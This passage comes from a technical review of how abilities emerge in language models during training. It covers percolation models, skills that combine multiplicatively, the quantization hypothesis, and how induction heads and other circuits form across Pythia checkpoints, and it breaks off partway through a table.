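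The theory also predicts the shape of the onset. Just above the threshold, the size of the largest cluster grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so its curve bends upward from near zero without a jump, much like the curves of the descriptive scores.

### Tests of the prediction

Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, |K|, from 14,800 to 38,800 and compared when the scores began to rise. If the onset time is proportional to |K|^α, dividing each curve's training steps by |K|^α should make all the curves bend at the same place. They tried different values of α to see which aligned the curves best.

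For the descriptive checks in free generation, the best value was the predicted 0.5. It remained 0.5 with twice as many entities or with the number of classes reduced to two. Adding properties did not delay learning of the grammar or the relative constraints, which suggests that a larger vocabulary does not slow all learning.

Unscrambling did not follow the prediction so neatly:

| Measure | Exponent α | Training time to onset if properties quadruple |
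|---|---|---|
| Relative checks | 0 | Unchanged |
| Descriptive checks in free generation | 0.5 | 2 times as long |
| Rank of a valid descriptor among all candidates, in unscrambling | 0.5 | 2 times as long |
| Unscrambling accuracy | 1.5 | 8 times as long |
| Unscrambling accuracy with 1,800 entities | About 2 | 16 times as long |
| Log-likelihood of the correct sentence, in unscrambling | 2 | 16 times as long |

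As a check, the researchers fitted two straight lines to each unscrambling curve and took the point where the lines met as the onset. This gave a similar exponent of 1.4. They have no explanation for the value of 1.5 or its rise towards 2. They suggest that a model must still learn a circuit for unscrambling after it has learned the rules, and that this takes longer in a more complex language.

The results for rank support this suggestion. Even within the unscrambling task, the model's estimates of which descriptors suit an entity change at the time the percolation model predicts. Correct answers appear at a different time, and the gap between the two times grows as the language gets larger. Learning the classes may therefore be necessary for unscrambling descriptive sentences, but something outside the percolation model determines when the ability appears. Several component skills may all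 have to become reliable first, since their success rates multiply.

The exponent of 0.5 is also somewhat uncertain. The largest language had only 2.6 times as many properties as the smallest, so its predicted onset is only 1.6 times later. For one measure, the average probability of a valid descriptor in free generation, any exponent from 0.5 to 1 could be expected to align the curves well. The researchers chose 0.5 because it aligned the onsets better when they left the vertical axis unscaled.

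A harder test is whether the onset occurs at the predicted number of pairs, and the paper's figures allow a rough calculation. About a quarter of the 128 sentences in a training step describe an entity, so each step includes about 32 pairs. The model should therefore pass the threshold of 4,025 pairs after about 126 steps, but the descriptive scores turn upward near step 10,000. By then, it has trained on about 320,000 pairs, including repeats. If all the pairs that can occur in training are equally likely, about 178,000 of these are distinct, or 44 times the threshold.

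Perhaps the model needs to see a pair several times before learning it. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four repetitions in their estimate of memorisation. If a line is added to the graph only after its pair has appeared four times, the graph reaches the threshold at about step 7,300, close to the observed onset. But this assumption also changes the predicted exponent to about 0.85. Each pair recurs less often when there are more properties, so quadrupling the number of properties would make the onset about 3.2 times as late, rather than twice as late. Simple versions of the percolation model can therefore match either the timing of the onset or its scaling, but not both.

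### What the attention maps add

*The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana et al., 2024), a workshop paper that preceded the full study, presented percolation as a mechanistic basis for how abilities emerge. But the graph represents the training data and contains no heads, layers or weights. Two different networks trained on the same sentences would have the same graph, even if only one had learned to use it. The order parameters measure the sentences the model produces, so they do not describe the network's components either.

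The definition's wording reflects this problem. The 2024 version required the model to acquire a "structure", and one example was the pair of attention heads behind the induction circuit. The 2025 version requires the model to learn "regularities" of the data, and the corresponding example is sensitivity to context. The newer wording is closer to what the experiments measured.

The most direct evidence about the network comes from maps of its attention patterns, recorded every 1,000 steps and averaged over 100 sentences. Attention first became sparse at around step 1,000, with each position drawing on only a few others. In sentences with a verb and an object, the pattern was largely stable once the model had learned the relative constraints, at around step 5,000. It then grew sharper, with more weight on tokens that already received attention. This sharpening resembles gradual strengthening,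 but it happened after the onset.

A later change occurred in descriptive sentences, where the model needs information about the subject to choose a suitable descriptor. Until about step 30,000, the linking verb and the descriptor attended little to the subject directly, and then their attention to it increased substantially. This looks at first like new assembly, because a connection seems to appear where there was almost none.

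However, the descriptive scores began to rise about 20,000 steps earlier. Either weak attention was enough at first, or the information about the subject took an indirect route. The attention maps show such a route in other sentences, where the verb attends to the adverb before it and the adverb attends to the subject. The later increase in attention could then have replaced or strengthened a connection that already worked.

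The attention maps can't settle this, because an attention weight doesn't show what information a head moves or whether the output depends on it. Lubana and colleagues did not remove or patch any heads, and they did not train probes for the class of the subject. Other researchers have probed models trained on small programs for similar hidden information. If a probe could read the class at step 5,000, the information would have been available well before the descriptive scores rose.

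### Later experiments on training data and circuits

More recent work supports the idea that a connection in the data is not enough. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used a task with three input tokens. A random table mapped the first two tokens to a hidden value, and a second random table mapped that value and the third token to the answer. If two opening pairs gave the same answer when followed by the same third token, a model could treat the pairs as interchangeable. The researchers drew a graph linking inputs that differed only by such a substitution.

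With 5,000 training examples, this graph already linked every test question built from familiar steps to a training example. But even with 10,000 examples, models learned some of these questions much faster than others. They generalised quickly when many shared contexts supported a link and improved late when few did, even over 50,000 passes through the data. On questions the graph did not reach, they stayed at the chance level of 1 in 50. These results fit the idea that the models in the language experiments needed repeated evidence before they could use a pair.

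Chang and colleagues also examined the activations of a trained model. Opening pairs with the same hidden value had similar activations, and these clusters were tighter the more supporting contexts a question had. They compared questions only at the end of training, so their results do not show whether the clusters formed gradually or suddenly.

Other studies have followed the internal changes over time:

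- *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. With enough different chains in the training data, the network changed abruptly from a simple general solution to one that was optimal on unseen chains. The paper attributes this to the formation of a particular subcircuit and predicts how its formation time depends on sequence length, which experiments confirmed.
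- Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text. Accurate predictions began when the activations formed an ordered curve that represented the number of characters so far.
- *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) studied delayed generalisation of grammatical rules. Directions in the activations that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences strengthened during pretraining. The layer where they were clearest differed between rules.

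The Markov chain study gives the best evidence for new assembly, because it links the abrupt change to a specific part of the network. It also found that below a certain number of chains, the network memorised them instead of generalising. The study attributes this threshold to a race between subcircuits that learn at different speeds, an explanation that does not require the training data to become connected at that point.

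Power laws for onset times can also arise without percolation. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived them from the way a transformer learns to concentrate its attention on a few tokens, and observed them in small transformers. At the start of training, attention usually spreads evenly over the context, so the relevant token contributes little and the model receives only a weak signal to attend to it more. An exponent measured over a narrow range of language sizes therefore can't show that percolation is the cause. A better test would vary the connectivity of the training data while keeping the number and frequency of pairs the same. The percolation model predicts that the onset would move, whereas an account based only on attention gives no obvious reason for it to.

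### Percolation in other settings

Some researchers have applied percolation to the model instead of the data. Zhao describes a graph whose nodes are the regularities a model has learned and whose edges connect those it can combine. In this account, an ability appears exactly when the graph forms a large connected component that is relevant to the task. Testing this would require a way to tell which regularities a trained model has learned and which of them it can combine.

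*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) measured something similar in a simplified system called CoNet. During training, separate "skill islands" merged until one large cluster dominated. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* models training as percolation, in which parts of the network merge in groups as training drives it towards simpler subnetworks. Neither paper shows that the clusters in the formal language experiments correspond to circuits.

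Percolation may also occur without further training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid. They gave Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, a long random walk between neighbouring words and had it continue the walk. They measured the total probability it gave to valid next words, which is a continuous metric.

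The score rose slowly as the prompt grew longer, then much faster after a certain point. Copying neighbours that had already appeared in the prompt could not explain the curve. The sum of the squared distances between the activations for neighbouring words reached its minimum shortly before the fast rise, when the activations had taken on the shape of the grid. In a preliminary test, changing the activations along the main directions of this shape affected the model's ability to choose valid words.

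The fast rise began later on larger grids, and its starting point followed a power law in grid size. Park and colleagues suggest the model may have to see enough links to form a large connected part of the grid, but they call this analogy to percolation "still loose". Their grids were small, and they say a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by at least a factor of 100.

The model's weights did not change during this experiment, so circuits that already existed must have produced both the new arrangement of activations and the sharp improvement in predictions. Similarly, a model in training might already have a general circuit for inferring classes from shared properties, but improve suddenly only when it has learned enough pairs for the circuit to work with.

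*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the word-walk task and again found that the activations came to match the underlying graph as the prompt grew, but the models often could not use that information flexibly in other tasks.

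## Sharp abilities from gradually learned component skills

In the formal-language experiments, unscrambling may have improved late because several component skills had to become reliable first. If a task needs k skills, and a model applies each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^k. The table shows how reliable each skill must be for the whole task to succeed 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

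| Skills needed | 10% success | 50% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With ten skills, steady gains in each produce a late, steep rise in the task score, most of which happens while p climbs from 0.79 to 0.99. Improving every skill by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the task score when p is 0.5, and about 4 points when p is 0.9.

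Exact match on an answer of several tokens follows the same formula, but only because the scoring requires every token to be right. In other cases, the product comes from the structure of the task, so changing the metric doesn't remove it. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the inventor of dynamite was born?", the model has to find Alfred Nobel, then Sweden, then Stockholm. If one lookup fails, the one-word answer is wrong and contains nothing that deserves partial credit. Even the probability of the right answer, a continuous metric, stays low until all three lookups are fairly reliable. Researchers can find the gradual progress only by testing the lookups separately or by looking for their results inside the model.

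### Multiplicative emergence in an image model

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The 5,000 training images covered four of the eight combinations. The researchers then asked the models to generate the other four, including a small blue triangle, which differed from every training combination in at least two properties.

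By the fourth pass through the training data, the model drew roughly the right shapes and sizes, but its images were still mostly red after the tenth pass. It could draw combinations that differed from the training data in one property at around the 20th pass, and the small blue triangle at around the 40th, when accuracy rose suddenly.

The researchers measured accuracy by training one classifier per property and multiplying the three probabilities. When they averaged the probabilities instead, the same images gave a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection is somewhat persuasive here, because a small red triangle can be partly right, unlike a wrong one-word answer. Okawa and colleagues consider the average misleading because the request was for all three properties at once.

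The multiplication also explains less of the result than the title suggests. The model was already good at shape and size, so the late rise mostly followed its improvement in colour, which came only in the final stage of training. The classifiers examined the finished images, not the network's activations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needed a new circuit to change colours.

Okawa and colleagues also give a simple model of the timing. In the model, a network has probability p at each training step of acquiring each ability it still lacks, independently of the others, and it never forgets an ability. After t steps, it has all n abilities with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. If p is 0.01, this probability reaches one half after about 69 steps for one ability, 122 for two, 203 for five and 269 for ten.

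Requiring more abilities delays the rise in probability but doesn't shorten it. With one ability, the probability climbs from 10% to 90% between about steps 10 and 229, and with ten, between steps 157 and 454. The second climb looks sharper only on a logarithmic time axis, because it spans less than a threefold increase in time, compared with more than twentyfold for the first.

The abilities in this model also appear abruptly. The smooth curve averages over many possible training runs, and a single run goes from failure to success when its last ability arrives, much like Krakauer and colleagues' program that works only once its final component is in place.

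### Skill combinations and falling loss

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, asked how quickly combinations of skills should improve as loss falls. Their derivation rests on three assumptions:

- Understanding a piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, which nature draws at random from a large set. One such skill is working out what a pronoun refers to.
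- Multiple-choice questions can test this understanding, and a model's average loss on them closely tracks its excess loss. Excess loss is the part of the pretraining loss above the minimum that the unpredictability of language allows.
- Excess loss falls with scale according to a known scaling law.

A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that need that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on texts that need all of them. A low average error doesn't guarantee competence at most skills, because the model's mistakes could cluster on particular ones. Arora and Goyal use the random mixing of skills to limit how far the mistakes can cluster.

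Their main result is that if excess loss falls to 1/m of its earlier value, the theory guarantees the same competence at combinations of m skills as it earlier guaranteed at single skills. The proof joins m texts into one longer text, which is up to m times as likely to contain a mistake, and treats each combination as a single skill.

The product formula gives nearly the same answer when errors are small, since (1 − ε)^m is about 1 − mε. A model that gets single skills right 80% of the time would get pairs right 81% of the time after its error halved, and groups of four right 81% of the time after it halved again. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text roughly halve the excess loss. Pairs therefore reach the old single-skill level after scale increases tenfold, groups of four after a hundredfold increase, and groups of eight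 after a thousandfold increase. These are lower bounds on progress, which could be faster. Arora and Goyal call the process "slow emergence".

A set of 10,000 skills has about 10³² combinations of eight, so even 10 trillion tokens of training text would contain almost none of them. A model that is competent at most of these combinations must therefore be able to combine skills that never appeared together in its training text. The derivation doesn't explain how the model does this, because it takes the scaling law as given to avoid analysing training or mechanisms. The model could have had a general circuit for combining skills all along, or formed one shortly before the combinations began to work. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds a random-graph threshold to skill composition, much like the percolation threshold, but it also describes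 skills rather than circuits.

### Skills that arrive in discrete steps

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the reverse, that individual skills arrive suddenly and only their average improves smoothly. Under this hypothesis, models learn indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, which they either have or lack. They learn the most useful quanta first. How often quanta are needed to predict text follows a power law, with the j-th most common having a frequency proportional to j^−(α+1).

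A model that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. If each missing quantum adds the same loss each time it is needed, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of the remaining frequencies, which is close to n^−α/α. The excess loss therefore falls as a smooth power law, even though the model learns each quantum abruptly. When α is 0.4, doubling the number of quanta learned removes about 24% of the remaining excess loss.

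Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help predict the answer, so partial progress isn't possible. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. With α = 0.4, the value they used, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, the 10th about 1.4% and the 100th about 0.05%. When the network learns the 100th subtask, the loss on that subtask falls to almost zero, but the average loss barely changes.

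Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing in a similar experiment with 64 subtasks. The drop in overall loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop in loss on the median subtask.

They also trained networks on composed tasks, each of which combined two yes-or-no results, one specific to the task and one shared by all the tasks. The answer was "no" only if both results were "yes". A network that has learned only the first result can determine the answer half the time and must guess otherwise, so its loss should average half a bit. On the task the researchers highlight, the loss levelled off near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared result. A composed ability can therefore improve in visible stages if one component alone determines some of the answers.

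Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived the shape of such a jump. Their mathematical model contains every skill from the start, and training changes only the strength of each. That strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, a and b. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the reverse, so both change slowly while they are small and quickly once they have grown. With many training examples, the strength R after time T is

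R(T) = S / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1)e^(−2ηfST)),

where S is full strength, R₀ the starting strength, η the learning rate and f the skill's frequency.

With time measured in units of 1/(2ηfS), a skill that starts at 1% of full strength takes 2.4 units to reach 10% and another 4.4 to reach 90%. If it starts at 0.01%, it takes 7.0 units to reach 10% and still only 4.4 more to reach 90%. The curve shows a long plateau followed by a steep rise, even though the skill strengthens gradually and nothing new forms.

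A real network starts without such skills and must construct them. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by slowing the equation by a factor of 22, which they fitted to a two-layer network learning one skill. The slowed equation then predicted when a similar network would begin to learn each of five skills, though the network took longer than predicted to perfect them. In a transformer, too, the time before a skill began to emerge was inversely proportional to the skill's frequency.

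The same learning curve describes both a model with every skill built in and a network that has to learn them, so the curve's shape can't show whether a circuit is new or has only grown stronger.

### Signs of composition in language models

Evidence for discrete skills in language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens of text. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many of these skills, which they call quanta. But they say the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete is probably their riskiest, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the abrupt drops could also be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

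Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps by splitting the change in loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, ordinary loss curves separated the examples only by digit position, while the split curves also separated out those that involve carrying a digit. The method dates a breakthrough to the moment of greatest acceleration. Every curve has such a moment, so the date alone doesn't show that the change was abrupt.

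Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested composition more directly. They evaluated checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite task reached a fixed accuracy threshold no earlier than its components. In 19 it reached the threshold before one component, and in three before both. If a composite's accuracy were the product of its components' accuracies, it could never reach the threshold before either of them. The 22 exceptions suggest that the models sometimes solved the composite task another way, or that the separate test of a component was harder than using it within the larger task.

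Liu and colleagues also predicted each composite task's learning curve from other tasks with similar internal activations. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their components lack, perhaps a circuit for chaining operations. Exact-match scoring could also contribute to this result, because it would affect many composite tasks in the same way.

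### A minimum depth

The compositional account assumes that a model has enough layers to carry out all the steps. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) describes a task for which a shallow transformer has too few. In this task, called the retrieval problem, the model follows a chain of D links, as in "a = 3, b = a, c = b, what is c?" With one link, this is the task an induction head performs.

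Muşat proved that a transformer needs at least log₃(2D) layers to follow a chain of D links, under two assumptions. The first is that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, such as a token or a place in the sequence. The second is that a position copies everything held at any position it attends to. Each position then starts with a link to its neighbours in the chain, and each layer can at most triple the stretch of chain that a position covers. A chain of four links therefore needs at least two layers, and a chain of five needs at least three.

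The proof leaves out several practical limits, including that a language model's attention reaches only backwards. It requires only one layer for a single link, although the induction circuit normally needs two.

Muşat presents the result as a strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage. It is one for this task, because no metric can show progress on a final answer the network cannot reach. But the result probably explains few of the abilities that emerge in large models. By the same formula, 12 layers would be enough for a chain of more than 250,000 links, so large models must run into other limits first.

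Depth alone wasn't enough in the experiments either. Muşat trained 64 transformers, with one to eight layers, to produce only the last token of a three-link chain, and all of them failed. Transformers learned the task when the training targets also included the intermediate tokens. In a 24-layer transformer, an induction head appeared abruptly after about 450 passes through the training data. More heads then formed one by one, each reusing the earlier ones, and the loss for each successive link fell as they formed. The resulting circuit was new, but it grew from an existing one.

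### Telling composition from new assembly

The compositional account predicts that, before the ability appears, the model already computes the intermediate results and can combine them. Suppose a task has five steps, and each is measured to work on 90% of prompts at an early checkpoint. If failures are independent, all five steps should work on 59% of prompts. Even if they aren't, all five must work on at least 50%, because each step fails on only 10%. If the model still answers only 5% of prompts correctly, unreliable steps can't explain the low score. The connection between the steps is probably missing, as new assembly predicts.

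Patching can directly test the connection between steps. Researchers would choose a prompt on which an early step fails and insert the correct intermediate result from another prompt. If the model then answers correctly, the later steps could already use that result, which supports the compositional account. If the answer doesn't change, patching in the relevant attention pattern from a later checkpoint would show whether a missing connection caused the failure. Further training, including reinforcement learning, might connect skills that pretraining left separate.

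Third, the model may not use the components at all. When Minniti and colleagues made questions about a composed task five times as common as questions about its component, the networks mostly learned the composed task first, apparently by a direct shortcut. In such a network, a probe might later find the component's result, but changing that result would have little effect on the answer.

Researchers would also have to trace how each component skill first formed, since a skill that improves gradually may depend on a new circuit that forms slowly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learned internal features before suddenly mastering a task. Those features may have been too unreliable to produce correct answers together, or they may have been reliable for some time before anything connected them.

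## Circuits followed across training checkpoints and model sizes

Researchers can identify the circuit behind an ability in a trained model, then look for it in earlier checkpoints to find out whether its components existed before the ability appeared. They have done this most often for induction heads, whose task is simple enough to describe exactly.

### Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning

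Language models predict later tokens better than earlier ones because more context precedes them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this in-context learning and measure it as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token and on the 500th. They followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and then stayed there, and it varied little between small and large models.

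Induction heads formed in the same period. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and draws most on the positions where the two match. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and that each word is one token:

1. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about "Mrs" to the position of "Dursley".
2. An induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query and key match at "Dursley".
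3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The models' predictions changed as one would expect from this circuit. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they became much better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier uses of the name. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Loss is a continuous metric, so a scoring cut-off can't explain the jump.

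There is also causal evidence, mostly from small models. In the experiment described earlier, which gave one-layer models this ability, the researchers replaced the key k at position j with σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_(j−1), where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. This let each key include the preceding token without help from another head. They also switched off individual heads in small models without MLPs and found that almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the beginning of the jump until the end of training.

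The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in them, and saved only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, compared with 200 for each small model. For most of the large models, the checkpoints nearest the jump are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls during it. They also suggest that models may learn to combine heads across layers in general at this point. Other mechanisms could then form alongside induction heads and account for part of the improvement.

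### The parts of an induction circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated which parts of the circuit cause the jump. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by an image to classify. Labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, when the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence. It then rose suddenly to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

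The researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit "clamped": they supplied those parts' correct activations from the beginning and let the network learn the rest. When the network only had to learn to copy the label, its loss fell smoothly, without a plateau. The same was largely true when it only had to learn to match the images. When it had to learn both the previous-token step and the matching, the loss again plateaued briefly and then dropped rapidly.

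Singh and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model similar to Nam and colleagues', except that it multiplies more than two quantities. In a simplified version, three numbers a, b and c each start at 0.1, and gradient descent adjusts them so that abc approaches 1. The rate at which a grows is proportional to bc, which is only 0.01 at first. The product therefore takes about 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, but only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. If b and c are fixed at 1, a grows fastest at the beginning and the plateau disappears.

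The timing of the jump depends on whichever part is slow to learn. More image classes delayed the matching, more possible labels delayed the copying, and either change delayed the jump. This supports the view that training assembles a new circuit, because the circuit depends on connections that the untrained network lacks, but its parts can improve gradually. The experiment does not measure how strong each part was at each moment of ordinary training, because the clamped parts were perfect from the start.

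The same networks also show why removing one head at a time can mislead. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy by itself, and the other seven together reached about the same accuracy without it. Removing any one of the others would have had almost no effect, so a researcher might have concluded that the head played no part in the task.

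### Four tasks in the Pythia models

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extended this approach to four tasks in Pythia models:

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary", not "John" |
| Gendered pronouns | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he", not "she" |
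| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | A number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are", not "is" |

They scored each task with a continuous metric. For the first two tasks, this was the difference between the logits of the right and wrong words (a logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability). For the other two, it was a difference in probability.

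The researchers searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used gradients to estimate how much the score would change if they replaced the value carried by each connection between components with its value from a contrasting prompt, such as one with the names swapped. They ranked the connections by this estimate and defined the circuit as the smallest set of top-ranked connections that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance when all the others carried their values from the contrasting prompt.

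Four kinds of attention head in these circuits appeared at about the same time as the abilities they support:

- **Induction heads** formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens. Performance on greater-than rose immediately afterwards.
- **Successor heads**, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", formed at a similar time and also support greater-than.
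- **Name-mover heads**, which attend to the correct name and copy it, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. This was during or just before the improvement in indirect object identification.
- **Copy suppression heads**, which here lower the probability of the repeated name, formed over the same period but at different speeds in different models.

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar amount of training, and beyond a certain size, more parameters did not speed up learning. On indirect object identification, the models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. The training text might explain the similar timing, since all the Pythia models trained on the same dataset. Tigges and colleagues connect the timing to the hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues that models learn the most frequently needed skills first.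 *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) examines which properties of natural text encourage copying and so lead to induction heads.

The study is more informative about onsets during training than about onsets across model sizes, because every model could learn most of these abilities. Only the 70-million-parameter model failed to learn indirect object identification. All four tasks are also simple, and their answers begin with a single predictable token. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which could have a wider range of solutions, would show different trends.

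Timing alone can't show that the heads caused the abilities. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a head and an ability that appear at the same checkpoint could have formed in either order. Patching attention patterns between checkpoints, as *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* does, tests causation more directly.

The method also works poorly before the onset, where the three hypotheses differ most. A circuit must preserve at least 80% of the model's preference for the right name. That is 2.4 logits if a trained model prefers it by 3, but only 0.04 if an early checkpoint prefers it by 0.05, and an arbitrary set of connections might produce a difference that small. Tigges and colleagues accept that circuits found at such checkpoints generally mean little. They also measured the behaviour of heads only inside the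 circuit found at each checkpoint, so a name-mover head that seems to be missing may already have existed in weak form outside the circuit.

### Interference before the onset

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that Pythia models get worse at indirect object identification during this early period. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name over the repeated one 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, while its loss on ordinary text was still falling. Its accuracy later rose to nearly 100%.

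A group of attention heads caused part of the early error by copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the right answer. When they changed the name the heads read, the heads supported the new name instead. This happened in all four models tested, which had between 160 million and 1 billion parameters.

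At this stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name in the 160-million-parameter model gave less than 1% of its attention to the relevant mention, and its output had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the weights of the trained suppressing head into early checkpoints of three models. This produced 35% to 68% of the improvement the models would make by the end of training.

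These results suggest that the suppression step was newly assembled, because supplying a part that barely worked before produces much of the later behaviour. The rest of the improvement must depend on other changes. But the model already had active copying heads before the onset. As accuracy recovered from 32%, it also had to pass through 50%, where the model would have appeared to be guessing even though it was using information about the names.

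The warning from Barez and colleagues about starting from the finished circuit applies here, because a list of the heads that help the trained model would have left out heads that pushed it towards the wrong answer early in training.

### Stable algorithms with changing heads

Circuits also keep changing after the onset, often without much effect on performance. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues found that a middle-layer head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost that function at about 30 billion. Its main successor also lost the function late in training, just as a head in a later layer acquired it.

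To find out whether the model had changed its method as well, they described the trained circuit for indirect object identification as three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in larger models also duplicate-token heads, detect that one name has occurred twice. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to its earlier occurrence.
2. Another group, called S-inhibition heads, uses this information to direct the name-mover heads away from the repeated name.
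3. The name-mover heads copy the remaining name, and copy suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

For each step of the algorithm, the researchers removed the heads they had identified and compared the effect with that of removing every head that could have contributed. The identified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These figures stayed fairly stable across checkpoints in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even as individual heads changed function. The measurements begin only once every type of head is present, so they show that the algorithm persisted but not how the model behaved before it formed.

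*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* shows a similar replacement at the level of single neurons, the units of an MLP. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model had learned subject–verb agreement by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training. At first, two attention heads carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, and later a different head did. Of the 21 neurons most important for processing the subject at step 18,000, 18 were still among the most important at the end of training, but they had begun to pass their information through the new head.

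Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found even more turnover among induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which each have about 1 billion active parameters. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the correct token was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. Only about a third of the heads that passed this test at either the first or the last stage passed it at both. In OLMo, the turnover came entirely from heads that became induction heads later, but in the other two models, strong early induction heads also lost the pattern.

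Some of these former induction heads still contributed to copying. One in OLMoE fell from 156 times the baseline to no more than the baseline because it had become a duplicate-token head. Removing it from the final model lowered accuracy on a copying test by 3.1 percentage points, from only about 4–5%. In Pythia, former induction heads instead attended mainly to the first token, and removing them made no clear difference. A change in a head's attention pattern can therefore mean that it has left the circuit or that it now performs another step in it.

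A study that tracks one head through training could therefore record a sudden loss or gain when the model's method has not changed.

### Gradual and abrupt formation

Xu also followed attention sinks, which are heads that attend strongly to the first token of a text whatever it contains. Their share of all heads appeared to rise gradually in Pythia and OLMoE but abruptly in OLMo, from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same text and differ mainly in that OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Xu concludes that architecture affects how abruptly the sinks form.

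The speeds are harder to compare than those descriptions suggest. The last column below divides each recorded rise by the amount of training it took:

| Model | Earlier share of sinks | Later share of sinks | Percentage points per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 11% at 6 billion tokens | 46% at 80 billion | 0.48 |
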